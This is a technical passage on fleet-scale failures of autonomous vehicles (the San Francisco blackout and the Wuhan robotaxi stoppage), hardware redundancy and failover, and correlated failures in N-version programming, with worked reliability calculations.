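A complete loss of service is usually the easiest to handle. A link that stays connected but delivers every message ten seconds late is harder, because a program that checks only for a connection will treat it as working. The tests should include slow, intermittent and outdated service as well as none. They should also cover long outages, because a car that copes well with one minute without contact may still have no sensible behaviour for the second hour.

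A learned controller can meet scenes unlike its training data, and using remote staff as a backup for those scenes is a reasonable precaution. A single odd junction leads to one request from one car, but a blackout or flood makes many streets look unfamiliar, so the whole fleet needs help at once.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic signals went dark across the city, and police had to direct traffic at some junctions. Waymo's cars had their own batteries and their software was running.

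The trouble arose because so many cars requested remote confirmation at dark signals at once that a backlog formed. Waymo says it introduced these requests out of caution early in its deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages. It eventually paused the service, directed its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves to avoid adding to the jams.

Waymo's account emphasises the more than 7,000 dark signals that its cars crossed, but San Francisco's transportation authority, SFCTA, reported after a public hearing in March 2026 that over 1,500 of the cars had stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. In at least 63 cases someone had to retrieve the car manually, and first responders did this themselves at least twice. At least three cars directly hindered emergency services. One ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and cars blocked firefighters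 on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

The two accounts are compatible, since one gives the number of crossings and the other the number of cars that stopped. A fleet can cross most of the dark traffic signals it meets and still block a city, because a stopped car holds up the traffic behind it.

The backlog that left cars stuck also delayed people who were trying to get them moved. The backup for a stuck car was a phone call to Waymo, and the company told the hearing that the surge had slowed its answers on the hotline for first responders. City officials said that a response took almost an hour in one case.

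Waymo has since said that it changed the driving software, gave its hotline staff more training and set up a system to handle the most urgent problems first. One software update gives the cars information about regional outages so they can cross dark junctions more decisively. But Waymo declined to tell the city's supervisors how many remote operators it has per car, how long the disabled cars blocked traffic, or when it would have enough capacity to respond faster. Without those figures, outsiders can't calculate how large a blackout the improved service could handle.

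### Why the queue grew

An example with invented numbers shows how sharply such a service can break down. A company runs 1,000 cars, and on an ordinary day each requests confirmation once every 100 minutes on average, which makes 10 requests a minute. Each answer takes a person 30 seconds, so the requests keep five people busy on average. The company employs eight people, who can answer 16 requests a minute. If the requests arrive independently, the standard queueing formula gives an average wait of less than two seconds.

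Then the power fails in an area that contains 300 of the cars, and each of those now makes a request after every 10 minutes of driving. They produce 30 requests a minute between them, and the other 700 cars still produce 7. Eight people can answer 16 of the 37. The backlog grows by 21 cars a minute at first and reaches about 85 after five minutes. It then grows more slowly, because a waiting car makes no new requests, and it levels off when requests and answers balance:

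300 / (10 + W) + 700 / (100 + W) = 16

W is the average wait in minutes, and solving for it gives about 20. At any moment, roughly 200 of the 300 cars in the dark area are stopped. About 115 of the cars elsewhere, where the lights are on, are also stopped because their requests join the same queue.

The company had 60 per cent more staff than the average number of requests required. If requests were independent, a minute with 37 of them would occur less than once in ten billion minutes. The blackout made them dependent by causing many at once, just as a flood can make several generators fail at once. A real queue could get worse than the one in this example, because stalled cars cause jams and jams create more unclear situations.

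Keeping up with 37 requests a minute would take at least 19 people instead of eight. The company would have to pay the extra staff on every ordinary day or be able to call them in within minutes. Reducing the number of requests is cheaper. If the cars in the dark area made a quarter as many, the eight people could keep up, with an average wait of about half a minute. Waymo's software update is meant to do this, but it gives up some protection, because nobody can correct a car that misreads a junction and proceeds without confirmation.

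### The Wuhan stoppage

On 31 March 2026, robotaxis of Apollo Go, a service run by the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped on roads across Wuhan. According to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026), police began receiving reports of blocked roads at 8:57 p.m., found that nobody was injured, and attributed the disruption to a suspected system failure.

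Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, cites media reports that at least 100 cars were involved and mentions online videos of other vehicles hitting some of them from behind. One passenger told Wang that his car had stopped on an elevated section of a ring road and that a 20-minute trip took nearly two hours. His calls to customer service went unanswered, and after half an hour an automated message in the car cited a "network issue". He could have opened the doors but stayed inside because of the passing traffic. The car left the main carriageway only after the in-car emergency system responded.

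Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a breakdown in communication with Baidu's servers was a more likely cause of so many simultaneous stops than the driving software. In July, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese news portal, stated as fact that losing contact with the cloud had triggered the cars' "minimum risk" strategy, which was to stop on the spot. The two accounts are consistent with each other and with what passengers heard at the time, but Zhu was inferring the cause from the pattern of stops, and the commentary gave no source.

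An official at the city's transport bureau said on 2 April that an investigation was under way and that the authorities would publish its findings. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported in September that Baidu had still not disclosed the specific cause or what it had changed. By then service had resumed in a few suburban districts, about four months after the stoppage, but not in the busy centre.

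News of the consequences for other companies also came from unofficial sources. In late April, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that China had stopped issuing new permits for driverless cars, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). Companies could keep running their existing cars but could not add any, start new trials or expand to new cities. Three agencies also called for local governments to review their own safety arrangements. Reuters could not immediately verify the freeze. In July, The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026) reported, again based on unnamed sources, that permits were gradually resuming in some cities after an industry-wide review had ended in late June.

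If the reported cause is right, each car followed its instructions by stopping when it lost its link. The fault would then lie in that rule. Because all the cars shared the rule and the servers, one event triggered it in all of them, and extra computers in each car would not have helped.

### When stopping is a safe state

Rules for driverless cars use the term "minimal risk condition" for the state that a car should reach when it can't complete its trip. SAE International, an engineering society, defines it in its standard J3016 as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. The definition covers both a car parked off the road and one stopped in its own lane. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, likewise allows a car to stop within its lane, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s².

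From the cruise controller's starting speed of 30 m/s (108 km/h), such a stop takes 7.5 seconds and about 113 m, and leaves the car stationary while others are still travelling at that speed. A following driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs 120 m to stop. If a bend or a lorry hides the stopped car until it is 80 m away, that driver will hit it unless the next lane is free. Stopping in a motorway lane is therefore a poor safe state, even for a single car.

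What the car should do instead depends on what it has lost. If its cameras and radar have failed, continuing is dangerous, and stopping in the lane may be the best option left. If it has lost only its link to the servers, its sensors and steering still work as before, so it can drive on in a limited way, for example at 30 km/h along streets already in its map, until it finds somewhere to park. Low speed helps because braking distance rises with the square of speed. From 30 km/h, braking at 4 m/s², the car can stop in about 9 m.

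A sensible order of preference for a lost link would therefore be to park off the road, then to pull over at the kerb, then to clear the junction and stop where others can pass, and to stop in the lane only when nothing else is possible. Zhu similarly thought the cars in Wuhan should ideally have pulled over to the roadside. The car must be able to do all of this with its own computers, because it can't get approval for a manoeuvre from the cloud when the cloud has failed.

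According to commentary on 凤凰网, a draft mandatory Chinese standard for automated driving, completed on 16 June 2026, requires a car to use its own systems to find a reasonable course of action when communication is unstable or remote help fails. The car may not simply pass the problem to remote staff. This is stricter than requiring that the car be able to stop, and an assessor can test it by cutting the communication link and watching where the car ends up.

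Judging cars one at a time still misses the risk that many will stop at once. Consider a fleet of 1,000 cars, each of which stops in a lane for 10 minutes once a month. Over a year the fleet spends 120,000 car-minutes blocking lanes, but the stops are spread out, so there is usually no more than one blocked lane in the city at a time. Now consider a fleet of the same size that blocks lanes only once a year, when a server failure stops every car for two hours. The total is again 120,000 car-minutes. A regulator who looked only at stopped time per car would rate the two fleets equal, although the second could block ambulances across the city for those two hours.

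Stopping is therefore a safe state for a fleet only if the streets still work when many cars stop at once. Designers need to limit how many cars may stand in traffic at the same time, and to enforce that limit even when their own servers are down. Cars can be programmed to leave main roads before parking. They can also space out their attempts to reconnect, so that the servers don't receive 1,000 requests in the first second after a restart. Police and firefighters need a way to move a car without having to reach the company by phone. This should be a last resort, since Waymo and the city of San Francisco agreed that first responders there were already removing too many disabled cars.

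### Taking cars off the road before a storm

An operator can also reduce the number of cars at risk before anything goes wrong. Waymo tried this twice in November 2026. On the morning of 18 November, a storm flooded parts of San Francisco. Waymo said it had tracked the storm for hours and scaled back operations before stopping the service entirely shortly after 11 a.m. (Focal News, *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets*, 2026).

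The remaining cars still had trouble. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) reports that at about 10:20 a.m. one stopped on Oak Street in front of water spouting from manholes, blocking one of the few lanes still passable. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, an entry in a public register of robot incidents, lists another disabled car at Bayshore Boulevard. A passenger elsewhere in the city posted that his car had pulled over more than ten times in an hour and a half and that he could no longer reach support. He guessed that too many people were calling. One post is weak evidence, but it matches what happened in the blackout.

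Stopping before deep water is the right decision for the car and its passengers, but on Oak Street it also obstructed traffic because the flood had left few other lanes passable. Each decision to pull over is also defensible, but a car that pulls over ten times makes poor progress across a city. A controller that treats each flooded street as a separate obstacle has no rule for abandoning the trip, so someone who has information about the whole storm has to decide when to do so.

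Four days later, Waymo decided to pause service before a storm arrived. On Sunday it announced that its Bay Area service would stop at 4 a.m. on Monday, as ABC News reported in *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). Heavy rain was forecast for Tuesday, king tides, the highest tides of the year, would peak on Tuesday and Wednesday, and the city had asked people to avoid nonessential travel. The early pause gave Waymo about a day to bring its cars in over dry roads, but it left passengers to find other transport in a holiday week.

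Taking even some of the cars off the road can help a great deal. In the queueing example, halving the fleet to 400 cars before the blackout would have cut the average wait from 20 minutes to about two, because the eight people could have kept up. But the company would have needed a warning, and only some hazards come with one. Forecasters predicted the November storms, while the substation fire in San Francisco and the failure in Wuhan struck fleets in full service.

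## Redundant hardware and failover

A computer can also fail while its power and network link are working. The usual protection is to install at least one spare that can take over. Arrangements differ mainly in how much of the spare is already running when the active computer fails.

### Spares and voters

A cold standby stays off until the active unit fails. A warm standby has power and a loaded program but does not track the plant's state. A hot standby reads the same sensors as the active unit and computes its own commands, which reach the actuator only after a takeover. In two-out-of-three voting, three units run all the time, and a voter passes on the output that at least two of them share.

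| Arrangement | Break in control when a unit fails | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cold standby | Tens of seconds to minutes | The spare may fail to start |
| Warm standby | About a second or more | Its data are out of date |
| Hot standby | A fraction of a second | Full power for two units |
| Two-out-of-three voting | None | Full power for three units, plus a voter |

Butler and Johnson (1995), in *Techniques for Modeling the Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Systems*, distinguish three kinds of standby by how often the idle unit fails. In their models, a cold spare never fails while idle, a hot spare fails as often as the active unit, and a warm spare falls in between. A cold spare therefore lasts longest, but it suits only plants that can run without a controller while the spare starts up. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics*, built a robot safety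 system from two small computers running neural networks that detect people, and found that a reboot took about 40 seconds. A boiler that heats up over an hour could run without a controller for that long, but a car at 30 m/s would travel 1.2 km in that time.

A hot standby for the cruise network needs almost no extra resources because the network fits on any chip. For a large controller that draws 8 kW, a hot standby draws another 8 kW, and the battery, generator and cooling need more capacity to support it.

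Two running units can also check each other, but a disagreement does not show which is right. *A Comprehensive Survey of Redundancy Systems* (Flad, Leyer and colleagues, 2026) describes double redundancy as suitable for detecting faults and triple redundancy as the usual choice for correcting them without interruption. Detection is enough if the plant has a safe state. A pair that stops on any disagreement is dangerous only when both units are wrong, and *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) calculates that this can be up to three times less likely than a wrong majority among three. However, the pair will stop more often, which is acceptable for a train but not for an aircraft.

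### Two out of three

The formula for voting appears in Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962), in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*. Let R be the probability that one unit works for the whole mission, and assume that the units fail independently and the voter never fails. All three units work with probability R³. Exactly two work with probability 3R²(1 − R), because any of the three could be the one that fails. The system survives in both cases, so its reliability is

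R³ + 3R²(1 − R) = 3R² − 2R³

For R = 0.99, this gives

3 × 0.9801 − 2 × 0.970299 = 0.9997

The chance of failure falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 3,400.

A real voter can fail too. Lyons and Vanderkulk considered 0.999 a reasonable reliability for a voter over one or two hundred hours. A single voter with that reliability raises the chance of system failure from 0.0003 to 0.0013, so most failures would come from the voter. They proposed using three voters as well. The three commands must eventually act on one machine, however, so designers of critical systems extend redundancy beyond the computers. Flad and colleagues cite the Boeing 777, which has triple electrical power, hydraulics and communication paths as well as triple flight computers.

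Voting among three units gives no benefit when each unit's reliability R is 0.5, and below that the three do worse than one. Any unit's reliability eventually falls below 0.5 if nobody repairs it. For example, a unit that fails once in 10,000 hours on average has R = 0.99 over the first 100 hours. After 10,000 hours, the probability that it still works is 0.37, compared with 0.31 for a voted triple. The triple does worse because any of its three units can break, and it fails at the second breakdown. Voting is therefore valuable on short missions, or where a technician soon replaces the first failed unit.

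### Downtime with repair

For equipment that people repair, the useful figure is the fraction of time it is out of service. A unit that runs for 10,000 hours between failures and takes 10 hours to repair is down for

10 / (10,000 + 10) ≈ 0.001

or 0.1 per cent of the time, which is almost nine hours a year. If two such units fail independently and either can do the job, both are down for 0.001 × 0.001, one part in a million, or about half a minute a year.

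If 5 per cent of failures stop both units, as in the generator example, those failures keep both down for 0.05 × 0.001 = 5 × 10⁻⁵ of the time. Failures that stop one unit at a time overlap for another (0.95 × 0.001)², or about 10⁻⁶, of the time. The total is about 50 times the figure for independent units. Butler and Johnson found the same factor for a system of three units with voting on a ten-hour mission. When 5 per cent of faults could each bring down the system on their own, its failure probability rose from 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.5 × 10⁻⁴.

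The fraction of faults that affect more than one unit matters more as units are added. In Butler and Johnson's example, a system of five very reliable processors has a failure probability of 10⁻¹¹ if every fault stays in one processor. To keep the probability below even 10⁻⁹, no more than two faults in a million may defeat the redundancy. Butler and Johnson considered it impractical to measure a fraction that small, and recommended designing out such faults instead.

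### Failures that nobody notices

A standby helps only if something detects that the active unit has failed. Butler and Johnson cite studies in which about 90 per cent of processor faults made the processor halt, which is easy to detect. In the other 10 per cent, the processor may keep sending output. Suppose a person notices such a failure after two hours and switches over by hand. Suppose also that 10 per cent of the standby's own failures stay hidden until a monthly test, so that it is already dead about 0.4 per cent of the time. The pair's downtime then has four sources:

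| Cause | Fraction of time | Minutes a year |
|---|---|---|
| Both units fail separately | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.5 |
| One cause stops both | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 26 |
| The active unit fails unnoticed | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 11 |
| The active unit fails and the standby is already dead | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 |

The simple calculation counts only separate failures, which cause about 1 per cent of the total. *Hybrid reliability modeling of fault-tolerant computer systems* likewise states in its abstract that once a system has enough spares, it mostly fails because it can't correctly detect a fault, isolate it and reconfigure.

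For a controller, the 11 minutes are also worse than the others because the faulty unit sends wrong commands to the plant throughout. One remedy is the self-checking pair, two computers that run in step and shut down together if their outputs differ. A hot standby made of such pairs needs four computers.

### A failover, step by step

Suppose computer A runs the cruise network and computer B is its hot standby. A sends B a short message, called a heartbeat, every 10 ms. The heartbeat should depend on useful work. In the system that Huang and colleagues built, each computer sends one only after delivering its safety output on time, so a program that has stopped producing results can't keep sending heartbeats. (A watchdog circuit can make a similar check without a second computer.)

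B waits for a set time, the timeout, before treating A as failed. Suppose one heartbeat in 1,000 gets lost. If B reacted to a single missing heartbeat, it would raise a false alarm every ten seconds on average. If it waited for two in a row, it would raise one about every three hours. If it waited for five, a timeout of 50 ms, false alarms would be hundreds of thousands of years apart by this calculation. The real interval would be much shorter, because a congested network delays many heartbeats at once. Huang and colleagues also chose a 50 ms timeout for heartbeats and detected their loss in 52 ms, but they allowed a silent sensor two seconds to filter out brief disturbances.

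B then has to decide whether to switch. A dead computer and a broken cable look the same to B. To tell them apart, it can check whether A's commands are still arriving at the throttle, or whether a third device can reach A.

B must then isolate A before taking control, for example by opening a relay that disconnects A from the throttle. A may only have frozen for 60 ms, and if it resumes, its program will continue sending commands.

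B also needs A's state, which is all the stored data that affects A's next command, such as the driver's set speed. The one-line throttle rule for ordinary cruise control also stores the sum of the speed error over time. On a steady climb the speed error is zero, so the whole throttle command, say 30 per cent, comes from that sum. A standby that started with a sum of zero would close the throttle on the hill.

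Engineers avoid such a jolt by choosing the sum so that B's first command matches A's last:

accumulated error = (last throttle − a × speed error) / b

The cruise network has no such sum to adjust. If B's first command differs from A's last, a limiter can spread the change over about half a second, but it must pass hard-braking commands without delay.

Failover takes 80 ms (50 ms for the timeout, 10 ms for the decision and 20 ms for the relay), which fits within one control cycle. During that time, the throttle holds its last setting and the car travels about 3 m.

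### Two units in charge

If the cable between computers A and B breaks while both still work, B may take over while A carries on. Engineers call this split brain. The throttle then receives two sets of commands, perhaps 0.5 m/s² from one computer and −2 m/s² from the other. In a database, two copies might each accept changes that the other doesn't receive, and someone has to reconcile them afterwards.

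A quorum rule prevents two units from taking control at once by requiring a unit to win votes from a majority of the group. This works because any two majorities share at least one member, and each member votes for only one unit at a time. Two computers are too few because neither has a majority when the link between them breaks. The third voter can be a cheap device that doesn't control the plant. If no unit can reach a majority, none may act, and the plant then needs a safe state or a separate fallback controller.

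Isolation achieves the same result physically, provided B confirms the relay has opened before it sends anything. A third method is to number each change of control. B's commands carry a higher number than A's, and the throttle rejects any command with a lower number than the highest it has received. This also stops commands from A that were still in transit when B took over.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

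A similar mistake with old instructions disrupted Amazon's cloud services in northern Virginia for more than 14 hours on 19 and 20 October 2025, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025). Many other services depend on DynamoDB, a database that programs find through DNS, the internet's directory of names and addresses. One component, the Planner, regularly wrote new plans for which addresses to list. Three independent copies of another component, the Enactor, applied the plans from separate sites, so that updates would continue if one copy failed.

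Each Enactor checked only once, before it started, that its plan was newer than the current one. That night one Enactor ran unusually slowly. While it worked through its list, a second Enactor applied a much newer plan and began deleting outdated ones. The slow Enactor's check was out of date by then, so it overwrote the new plan with its old one. The second Enactor then deleted that old plan, which removed every address for the database. The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state that blocked all three Enactors from making further updates, so engineers had to repair it by hand.

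Amazon reported that a design fault in the automation caused the failure and that none of the three Enactors had broken down. Checking the plan's age at every write would have stopped the old plan, just as the throttle rejects lower-numbered commands.

Later that morning, automatic failover caused further problems. A health-checking system tested new servers before their network settings had reached them, so healthy equipment alternately failed and passed the checks. The extra load slowed the health checks, which triggered failovers that took more working capacity out of service. Engineers restored the capacity by turning off automatic failover. AWS is adding a limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove when health check failures trigger failover.

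The company's support site failed over to another region as designed. It was also built to bypass an account-data service that stopped responding, but the service returned invalid data instead, and the site locked out legitimate customers for almost three hours. A learned controller is likely to fail in the same way, by producing a wrong output on time.

### A backup that failed first

On its maiden flight on 4 June 1996, the European rocket Ariane 5 carried two identical units that measured its orientation and movement, one active and one on hot standby. Both shut down about 37 seconds after engine ignition began. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the shutdowns to software that converted a number to a 16-bit integer, which can hold values only up to 32,767. The number depended on the rocket's horizontal speed, which was much higher than on Ariane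 4, where the same software had worked well.

On the first Ariane 5 flight, in 1996, the standby inertial reference unit failed first, when a number conversion overflowed. The active unit ran the same program on the same motion and failed one 72-millisecond cycle later, so there was no working unit to switch to. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The nozzles swung to their limits, and the rocket veered and broke up. The conversion was part of a function that served no purpose after lift-off.

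Neither unit had a hardware fault. The specification required the processor to shut down after any software error, and the unit couldn't restart in flight because its orientation was too hard to recalculate. Shutting down makes sense only after a random hardware fault, when the spare is probably healthy. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board suggested that the computers could have continued to provide their best estimates, and criticised a culture that addressed only random failures.

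The inquiry into the Ariane 5 failure also found that a ground test with simulated flight data would have exposed the fault. Nobody ran that test because the project partners had agreed to leave the new trajectory out of the inertial reference unit's specification. ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996) lists the corrections, which included testing the real electronics on real trajectories and no longer shutting the processor down when it detects a fault. Moving a neural network to a faster car or a new country carries a similar risk to reusing Ariane 4 software on Ariane 5, except that reading the network's code will not reveal which inputs it can't handle.

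### Copies of one network

Three copies of the cruise network protect against a broken chip. If radiation flips a bit in one copy's stored weights, for example, the other two outvote it. The copies should run on separate chips, though, because a single particle can disturb several neighbouring memory cells. Flad and colleagues cite radiation tests in which these multi-cell upsets made up 21 per cent of all upsets on an older chip and 59 per cent on one with smaller parts.

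Running three copies of the same model gives almost no protection against learned errors, because all three copies vote for the same wrong command. Separate sensors might give the copies slightly different inputs, but that helps only if the error covers a very narrow range of inputs. An engineer can demonstrate the problem by replaying an input known to produce a wrong command and watching all three copies agree. High agreement between copies is therefore evidence only that the hardware works. Better protection requires different models, which cost more to develop.

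Failover is harder for larger controllers that have internal memory. The cruise network uses only its five current inputs, so a standby can take over in one cycle. A network that tracks pedestrians may have stored the position of one who has just walked behind a van, and a standby that starts with an empty memory will lack that information. A hot standby builds up its own memory, but this requires running a second full model. Copying the memory to the standby instead can require a fast link, since copying 100 MB ten times a second takes 8 gigabits per second. It also copies any errors in the memory. A third option is to replay recent sensor data, but a standby that runs at twice real time needs ten seconds to catch up on the last ten seconds, which is too long on a motorway. Engineers can test failover by forcing a switch while the pedestrian is behind the van and comparing the car's path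 with a run without the switch.

Redundant computers can end up running different versions of a controller when an update reaches only one of them, or when a controller keeps learning in use. The difference goes unnoticed until a failover changes how the car drives. Comparing hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from the files, detects different weights or settings with almost no overhead. *Conflict-Free Replicated Data Types for Neural Network Model Merging* (2026) proposes comparing hashes of the results as well. If they differ, every copy adopts the result of one designated copy. This restores agreement with one more round of messages. However, if the designated copy is faulty, all the others adopt its error, and copies that differ only in rounding would trigger the procedure constantly.

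### Why exact voting breaks

Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum can change the result. With three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 twice gives 1,000, because each addition rounds back to 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010. A graphics processor (GPU) splits each long sum in a neural network among many small circuits, and the order of addition depends on the chip, the software and how many requests the GPU handles at once. *DiFR* (2025) notes that comparing outputs exactly is simple when the model, software and device stay fixed, but real deployments often mix them.

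In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran the same seven calculations on three types of GPU. With standard 32-bit software, none gave identical results on all three. Where two GPUs disagreed, 88 to 99 per cent of their output numbers differed, by at most about five parts in a million. A voter that required bit-identical outputs from different types of GPU would report a fault almost every time.

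Rounding differences of five parts in a million hardly matter to the cruise network. On a command of 2 m/s², they amount to 0.00001 m/s², so a voter could accept differences up to 0.05 m/s² with a huge margin. Separate radars that disagree by half a metre will cause much larger differences than rounding does. With three commands, a convenient rule is to use the middle one. If the commands are 0.499, 0.501 and 3.0 m/s², the voter sends 0.501 m/s², and it isolates the third unit if the disagreement lasts for several cycles. A tolerance hides smaller faults, but the middle value always lies within the range of the healthy units.

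Checking that redundant copies agree within a tolerance does not work when their outputs are choices. Suppose a controller gives nearly equal scores to two ways round an obstacle. One copy picks left, another picks right, and the average of the two leads into the obstacle. *Byzantine Accountability Without Consensus* (2026) includes a proof that, for rules that select among options, no limit on the input differences guarantees a limit on the output differences. Language models select among options at every word. When Cooper and colleagues ran three of them in the usual 16-bit format, at least two of the GPU types produced different text for 31 to 100 per cent of test problems, depending on the model and the test. Switching to 32 bits cut this to about 0.5 per cent or less. More precision reduces the number of flipped choices in proportion but never to zero, because some scores are always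 close enough to a tie.

One remedy is to fix the order of every sum. Cooper and colleagues did this for the layers that do most of the arithmetic, and results still differed on only one problem, in one of the 12 combinations of model and test. Their version ran faster than the earlier 32-bit method, but it can't use the GPUs' fastest matrix circuits, whose rounding varies between generations. *Byzantine Accountability Without Consensus* recommends whole-number arithmetic, which gives identical results on any correct chip, but converting a network may change its behaviour, so it needs testing again. *EigenAI* (2026) requires a single type of GPU, which is simple but exposes every copy to the same flaws in the chip's design. The Boeing 777 instead uses three dissimilar computers in each of its three channels.

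Redundant units can also agree on a manoeuvre before acting. When three units vote between two options, one option always gets a majority, and one extra exchange of messages lets all three carry out the same manoeuvre. For perception, *Envisioning a Safety Island to Enable HPC Devices in Safety-Critical Domains* (2023) suggests comparing what the units' outputs mean, such as whether both units detected the same object. The second unit can then be cheaper and less precise, as long as it catches large errors.

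The tolerance should come from measurement. *TAO* (2025) sets a separate one for each type of operation, using theoretical rounding limits and measured errors. An engineer can set one for a whole controller by running healthy copies on the same recorded drives and noting the largest difference between their outputs. The inputs must be identical. Cooper and colleagues found that one model's template inserted the current date, and runs on different days then diverged on up to 38 per cent of problems that would otherwise have matched. The engineer then flips bits in one copy's weights and counts how many of the resulting wrong commands exceed the tolerance. If many dangerous ones stay below it, the voter needs a tighter tolerance, which requires first making the healthy copies agree more closely.

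## Building redundancy from models that fail differently

Three copies of one network share every learned error, so a vote among them can't correct those errors. Voting could correct them if the three networks were different and failed on different inputs. Since the 1970s, engineers have studied whether different versions of ordinary programs fail on different inputs, and their findings are a useful starting point.

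### N-version programming

In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification without communicating. The versions run side by side, and the system uses the output that most of them produce. Algirdas Avižienis of UCLA and his colleague L. Chen described the method in 1977, and Avižienis became its best-known advocate. He expected isolated teams to make different mistakes, and suggested that voting might make the result more reliable even with less testing.

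The gain from majority voting can be very large, as in Butler and Finelli's example, but only if the versions fail independently. If three versions each fail independently on one input in 1,000, the majority will be wrong on only about three inputs in a million.

Knight and Leveson (1985), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether real versions fail independently. At two universities, 27 students each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to handle 200 typical inputs correctly before it ran on a million more. Six never failed, and the average version failed on about 700 of the million inputs. But two or more versions failed on the same input far more often than independence predicts, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence with 99 per cent confidence.

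*N-version design Versus one Good Version* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000) calculated from the same data how much voting would have helped. Across every possible set of three versions, the majority failed on an average of about 37 of the million inputs. If versions of the same quality had failed independently, the majority would have failed on no more than 1.5. Voting therefore made the program about 19 times as reliable, compared with nearly 500 times if the failures had been independent.

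### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain why isolated teams still fail together. For each input x, they define θ(x) as the proportion of all possible programmers whose version would fail on x. Two programmers picked at random both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over the inputs that occur in use,

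P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

If two versions failed independently, the probability that both fail on the same input would be the square of the average failure probability. The actual probability exceeds this by the variance in difficulty across inputs, so versions fail together more often whenever some inputs are harder than others, however well the teams are isolated.

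If three versions decide by majority vote, the probability of failure is the average of 3θ² − 2θ³ over all inputs, where θ is the probability that a version fails on a given input. Suppose no version fails on 99 per cent of inputs, and each has a 10 per cent chance of failing on the remaining hard ones. A single version then fails on 1,000 inputs per million. On a hard input, at least two of the three versions fail with probability 3 × 0.01 − 2 × 0.001 = 0.028, so the voted system fails on 280 inputs per million, compared with about three if the versions' failures were independent across all inputs.

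The result is worse if the hard inputs are rarer but make most versions fail. The table gives failures per million inputs for three cases, with a single version equally reliable in all three.

| Difficulty of the inputs | One version | Three versions | Very many versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equally hard | 1,000 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 in 100 is hard and defeats 10% of versions | 1,000 | 280 | 0 |
| 1 in 600 is hard and defeats 60% of versions | 1,000 | 1,080 | 1,667 |

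In the last row, voting makes the system less reliable, and adding versions reduces reliability further. *Odds Law* (2026) proves the general rule that, as the number of voters grows, the majority's error rate approaches the share of cases in which a typical voter is more likely to be wrong than right.

### The dispute over the experiment

Avižienis and three of his former students argued that Knight and Leveson had measured a casual classroom exercise rather than proper N-version programming. They objected to the short specification, the 200 acceptance tests and the lack of a formal communication protocol. They also cited a later UCLA experiment with stricter methods, in which the 82 faults that programmers removed before acceptance included only one identical pair.

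In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson pointed out that the UCLA group had counted identical faults in the code but had not tested whether versions failed on the same inputs. Different faults can make versions fail together, and many of the faults behind the joint failures in Knight and Leveson's own experiment were in unrelated parts of the programs. Knight and Leveson's versions also failed less often than those in the earlier UCLA experiments that reported failure rates, although one of those experiments may have used deliberately difficult inputs. By then, a group led by NASA had examined 20 programs developed by a method close to UCLA's and had also rejected the hypothesis that versions fail independently.

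The reply is convincing on independence, especially because one of the critics belonged to the NASA group. It leaves open whether better development methods would reduce joint failures, which nobody had tested in a controlled experiment. Knight and Leveson had studied one problem, and they concluded only that nobody should rely on voting for extremely high reliability, not that voting was useless.

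In 1997, Les Hatton argued that a gain as large as theirs could make three ordinary versions a better purchase than one excellent version. Littlewood and colleagues objected that the gain changes with the quality of the versions. When they removed the worst of the 27 programs one at a time, the gain fell from 19 to 7 after four removals and rose to 92 after 15. In NASA's data, by contrast, the gain was 12 and 64 in the two test conditions where single versions failed most often, but only 2 to 5 in the other four. A team therefore can't assume that a gain measured on mediocre versions will hold for good ones.

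### The experiment repeated with coding agents

N-version programming has always been expensive because it multiplies development costs. Coding agents, which are language models that write, run and correct programs, have made extra versions cheap. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the 1985 specification to 69 combinations of agent system, model and programming language. Forty-eight of the resulting programs passed the 200 acceptance tests, and the researchers ran these on a million random inputs.

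Their failures were also correlated. At least two versions failed on the same input in 429 cases, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Voting still helped. A single version failed on 387 inputs on average, while a majority vote of three failed on 131. Of the 17,296 possible sets of three, 11,844 (68 per cent) never failed, compared with 56 per cent of single versions.

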